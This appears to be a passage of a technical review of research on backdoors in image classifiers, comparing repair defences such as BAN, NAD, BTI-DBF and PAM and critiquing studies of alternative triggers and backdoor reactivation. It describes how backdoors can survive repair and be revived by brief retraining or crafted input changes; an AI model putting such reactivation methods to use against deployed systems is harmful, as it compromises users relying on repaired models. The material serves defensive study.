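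The paper describes this as a proof that backdoor training inevitably creates alternative triggers, but it rests on assumptions about how triggers shift the features, and much of it applies equally to clean models. A clean network also compresses its images and has a weight vector for "speed limit", so some pixel changes will raise its speed-limit score too. The paper's definition of the "backdoor region" doesn't separate the two cases either, because in its final form the region contains all features that the last layer assigns to the target class, including those of ordinary speed-limit signs. The geometric argument therefore can't show whether a repaired model is easier to push into the target class than a model that never had a backdoor, which has to be measured.

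### What still worked after repair

Abad and colleagues planted BadNets, Blended, WaNet and the input-aware attack (IAB) in ResNet-18 and VGG-19 networks, using CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. They then searched for a separate, limited pixel change for each image, rather than one trigger for all images. They looked for changes that led to the target class and also moved the features along $d$. On the unrepaired models, these changes succeeded for 63% to 100% of images.

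The researchers then repaired some of the models with BAN and with NAD, which trains a model to imitate a teacher's internal responses. NAD had an advantage over its usual setup because they trained its teacher on the unpoisoned dataset.

Like adversarial neuron pruning (ANP), BAN adds the most damaging small changes, or noise, to the model's neurons, because this pushes a backdoored model's answers towards the target class. To strengthen the signal, it also masks late-layer features, using the corrected first step of BTI-DBF described earlier to find the mask. It then runs the noisy network using only the features outside the mask and reports a backdoor if the predictions concentrate in one class. In its developers' CIFAR-10 tests on three architectures, BAN classified 97.22% of models correctly, compared with 78.61% for UNICORN and 60.56% for Neural Cleanse.

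The repair fine-tunes the model to give the right answers both with and without the noise:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathcal L(D_m,\theta)+\lambda_2\,\mathcal L(D_m,\tilde\theta),$$

where $\tilde\theta$ are the noisy parameters and $D_m$ is the clean set. It needs no trigger, but its developers used 5% of the training data, which is 2,500 images on CIFAR-10. Over five attacks, average ASR fell from 99.32% to 2.21%, and clean accuracy (ACC) from 93.80% to 92.43%.

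Abad and colleagues report the following success rates after repair, all for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | After BAN: original trigger | Alternative triggers | After NAD: original trigger | Alternative triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 11.73% | 80.88% | 8.92% | 63.38% |
| Blended | 9.44% | 87.48% | 7.86% | 79.11% |
| WaNet | 8.58% | 81.96% | 10.37% | 68.06% |
| IAB | 21.13% | 74.22% | 10.43% | 85.02% |

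In their tests, a clean model scores about 10% with a trigger, apparently because they count images that belong to the target class. The original triggers had therefore stopped working in every case except IAB after BAN. The alternative triggers still worked on most images, although none of these results reaches the "> 90%" the paper's introduction claims for repaired models.

In another experiment, the researchers gave the defender the exact trigger and fine-tuned the models on triggered images with correct labels, much as Wang and colleagues did with recovered triggers. The original trigger's ASR fell close to chance, again except for IAB. Alternative triggers computed before this repair often still worked, and new ones computed afterwards worked well too. The paper gives these results only as charts.

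They also tried the reverse, unlearning the alternative triggers instead of the original. The text first says that this failed to remove the original trigger, then that it failed to neutralise the alternative one, but according to the table captions, the figures are for the alternative triggers. On CIFAR-10, these triggers still worked on 96% to 99% of images for BadNets, Blended and WaNet, on both architectures. For IAB, they worked on 17.76% of images on ResNet-18 but 75.80% on VGG-19.

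The tables don't show how well the original trigger worked after this training. That figure would have been more useful to a defender because it would show whether unlearning a substitute pattern also disables the real trigger.

### The missing comparison with clean models

Small changes computed for a single image usually fool clean classifiers too, so the success rates above are evidence of a remaining backdoor only if they exceed a clean model's. But Abad and colleagues tested clean models only with the original triggers, not with their own search.

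This gap is serious because of the size of the allowed change. In the main experiments on unrepaired models, each pixel value could change by up to 32/255, about an eighth of its full range. The paper's appendix gives a default of 8/255, and it is unclear which limit applied in the BAN and NAD tests. If clean models also fail about 80% of the time under the same limit, the table shows ordinary fragility and provides no evidence about backdoors.

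Aiming the search along $d$ doesn't solve the problem. On unrepaired ResNet-18 models at 32/255, searching without the feature term had a success rate at least as high as searching with it in all 12 combinations of dataset and attack. The feature term did make the changes line up better with $d$, as intended. But moving along $d$ also raises the target class's score, so ordinary evidence for that class may lie partly along $d$.

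Running the same search for the other nine classes would have been a simpler check. If "stop" and "warning" were as easy to reach as "speed limit", the backdoor could hardly be the reason. The omission is a little surprising because the 2025 review of defence papers by Abad and colleagues, which shares three authors with the 2026 paper, lists behaviour under benign conditions as underreported.

In *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024) did include clean models. They kept the original trigger on each image and searched for a single extra pattern, the same for every image, that would make the trigger work again. The pattern could change each pixel value by at most 0.05 of its range, or about 13/255. The table gives average success rates when the attacker has full access to the model.

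| Network and dataset | Clean models | Repaired models |
|---|---|---|
| PreAct-ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 85.00% | 93.92% |
| VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | 68.80% | 85.15% |
| PreAct-ResNet-18, traffic signs | 53.33% | 67.14% |
| PreAct-ResNet-18, Tiny-ImageNet | 39.76% | 71.04% |

On the first CIFAR-10 network, most of the effect did not come from a backdoor. Without the clean models for comparison, 93.92% would have looked like proof that the backdoor had survived. The changes used by Abad and colleagues could be more than twice as large, and each had to work on only one image, so they would probably fool most clean CIFAR-10 models too.

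Every row still has a gap, and the one for Tiny-ImageNet is large. Some of it comes from models that the defences had not really repaired. On the first network, Neural Cleanse left the ASR of four of the seven attacks unchanged, and those models are included in the average. Without Neural Cleanse and NAD, which also often failed, the average is about 92%, still above the clean models' 85%. For i-BAU alone, the average was 84.77%, no higher than for clean models.

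Zhu and colleagues also tried to measure the remaining backdoor inside the network. They first identify the neurons that respond most to the trigger in the backdoored model. For each layer $l$, they then compare how these neurons respond to triggered images in two models, using a standard similarity score $S^{(l)}$. With A for the backdoored model, D for the repaired one, C for a clean one and $N$ for the number of layers, the backdoor existence coefficient is

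$$\frac1N\sum_{l=1}^{N}\frac{S^{(l)}_{D,A}-S^{(l)}_{C,A}}{S^{(l)}_{A,A}-S^{(l)}_{C,A}}.$$

The coefficient is 0 if the repaired model resembles the backdoored model no more than the clean model does, and 1 if the repaired and backdoored models respond identically. It stayed high for many repaired models whose attack success rate (ASR) was close to zero. It was lower for i-BAU, FT-SAM and SAU than for FST, which resets the last layer and fine-tunes the model. For most attacks, the backdoor was also easier to reactivate in models with a higher coefficient.

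A high coefficient doesn't necessarily mean that a backdoor is present, though. The repaired model was made from the backdoored one, often with only slight changes, while the clean model was trained separately. The repaired and backdoored models would therefore resemble each other even in neurons unrelated to the trigger. Computing the same ratio for those neurons would show how much of the similarity comes from this shared origin.

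### How easily a repaired model relearns its trigger

A different test gives clearer results. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024; not the group that introduced ULRL) trained repaired models for a few more passes on 1,000 images, of which one to ten had the original trigger and the target label. They chose this number because it was too few to plant a backdoor in a clean model. A repaired model that picks the behaviour up again must therefore have kept something of the old backdoor.

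One repair they tested, "exact purification", fine-tunes the model on images with the attacker's real trigger and correct labels. BTI-DBF does something similar with synthesised triggers. The table shows some results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with 5% of the training data poisoned. LC is a clean-label attack, and SSBA hides a different faint pattern in each image.

| Model | ASR before retraining, four attacks | BadNets after | Blended after | SSBA after | LC after |
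|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never backdoored | 0.6–0.9% | 0.20% | 8.12% | 1.26% | 1.33% |
| Exact trigger | 0.5–3.4% | 1.08% | 4.93% | 2.47% | 0.41% |
| BTI-DBF | 0.0–2.6% | 100% | 99.8% | 68.57% | 99.97% |
| ANP | 0.3–4.2% | 100% | 54.93% | 82.74% | 97.92% |
| FT-SAM | 2.0–4.8% | 100% | 78.93% | 72.20% | 97.91% |
| PAM | 1.1–4.9% | 3.90% | 2.69% | 3.31% | 8.31% |

Before retraining, all the repairs look about equally good. Afterwards, the model repaired with the exact trigger still behaves almost like one that never had a backdoor, while it becomes clear that BTI-DBF, ANP and FT-SAM left most of the backdoor in place. Repair with a synthesised trigger can therefore pass even the test of repair transfer, by disabling the attacker's real trigger, and still remove much less of the backdoor than repair with the real trigger.

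This is compatible with Abad and colleagues' finding that unlearning the exact trigger wasn't enough, because the two papers test different things. Min and colleagues show that the model has lost the link between the yellow square and "speed limit", but they don't test whether some other pattern still produces that label. Abad and colleagues do test this, but they have no clean models for comparison, so their result doesn't show that those other patterns use the old backdoor.

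To explain the difference between repairs, Min and colleagues mixed the parameters of each repaired model $\theta_1$ with those of the original backdoored model $\theta_0$:

$$\theta(t)=(1-t)\,\theta_0+t\,\theta_1.$$

When the repair used the exact trigger, ASR stayed low until the mixture was more than 80% backdoored model. With the other repairs, ASR had already risen above 20% on the backdoored model's half of the path. Along the direction that matters for the backdoor, these repairs had moved the model only slightly past the point where the trigger stopped working, so a little training could restore the backdoor.

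Their own method, path-aware minimisation (PAM), tries to push the model further away. At each step it computes the gradient at a point slightly closer to the backdoored model,

$$\theta+\rho\,\frac{\theta_0-\theta}{\|\theta_0-\theta\|_2},$$

and uses that gradient to update $\theta$. A model that already resists the trigger learns little from more triggered images, but the shifted one still makes mistakes and so still produces useful gradients.

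PAM trains on the same synthesised images as BTI-DBF, so trigger quality can't be the only reason that BTI-DBF's repair was shallow. PAM's results suggest that a better training method can make up for much of the inaccuracy in the triggers, at least when they are as good as BTI-DBF's were here, although Min and colleagues argue that accurate triggers are crucial for a lasting repair. PAM did less well on Tiny-ImageNet, where average ASR after retraining was 7.48%, although the paper claims less than 4.5% on all three datasets. The researchers also used different values of $\rho$ for different attacks on CIFAR-10, which a real defender can't do. However, they found that performance changed little once $\rho$ was above 0.3, and they suggest raising it only as far as clean accuracy allows.

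This weakness can do harm only if someone retrains the model, for example if a customer adapts a repaired road-sign model to local signs using photographs that an attacker had access to. Min and colleagues also tried to reactivate the backdoor without changing the model, by training a small network to change each image slightly. Their first version fooled clean models too, and they suspected that it was producing ordinary adversarial changes.

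They then penalised changes that also fooled the model repaired with the exact trigger. With this penalty, the changes raised the ASR of repaired models by 66 percentage points on average but rarely worked on clean models or on images without the trigger. This is better evidence than a success rate alone, but it isn't conclusive, because the penalty selects for changes that don't work on clean models. The small network also takes the whole image as input, so it could learn to detect the yellow square and add a misleading pattern only when the square is present, even if the classifier no longer responds to the square.

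Abad and colleagues conclude that a repair has to remove the backdoor region in feature space, but they don't test a method designed to do so. The latent-shift repair by Iwahana and colleagues comes close to such a method, since it estimates the shift towards the target class and trains the model to answer correctly despite it. Its ASR figures given earlier were measured with the attackers' own triggers, so they don't show whether it also protects against alternative ones.

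### Whether any working pattern is enough for detection

Alternative triggers could also help the defender. Abad and colleagues say these triggers make backdoors easier to detect than people had assumed, because a defender needs to find only some pattern that activates the backdoor, even if it differs from the attacker's trigger.

Earlier work supports this for patches. In *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken*, Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020) used an early form of the smoothing later used in SmoothInv to produce altered images in which the backdoor often showed up as patches of unusual colour. People then picked out these patches and pasted them onto other images. For one five-class ImageNet model, the best patch worked on 89.20% of images, compared with 72.60% for the attacker's trigger.

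Sun and colleagues ran a user study with models from the TrojAI competition. Patches made by participants worked on 97% of images for backdoored models but only 6% for clean ones. These participants also identified backdoored models with 89% accuracy, compared with 52% for a group that saw only heat maps of clean images. Each group had only five people, and the models came from the competition's practice round. But the study includes the comparison that the 2026 paper lacks, and each patch had to work on many images.

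Abad and colleagues' per-image changes are much less useful for detection. A defender who finds such a change for "speed limit" could probably also find one for "warning", and for most classes of a clean model. Checking whether the change aligns with $d$ would require the attacker's trigger, because they use that trigger to compute $d$.

The target class is also hard to identify. When the researchers searched for any change that caused a misclassification, without choosing the wrong class in advance, backdoored CIFAR-10 models seldom predicted the target class. For WaNet, they did so only 1.03% of the time. The defender would have to search every class and then judge which result is suspicious, as Neural Cleanse does using the size of its masks.
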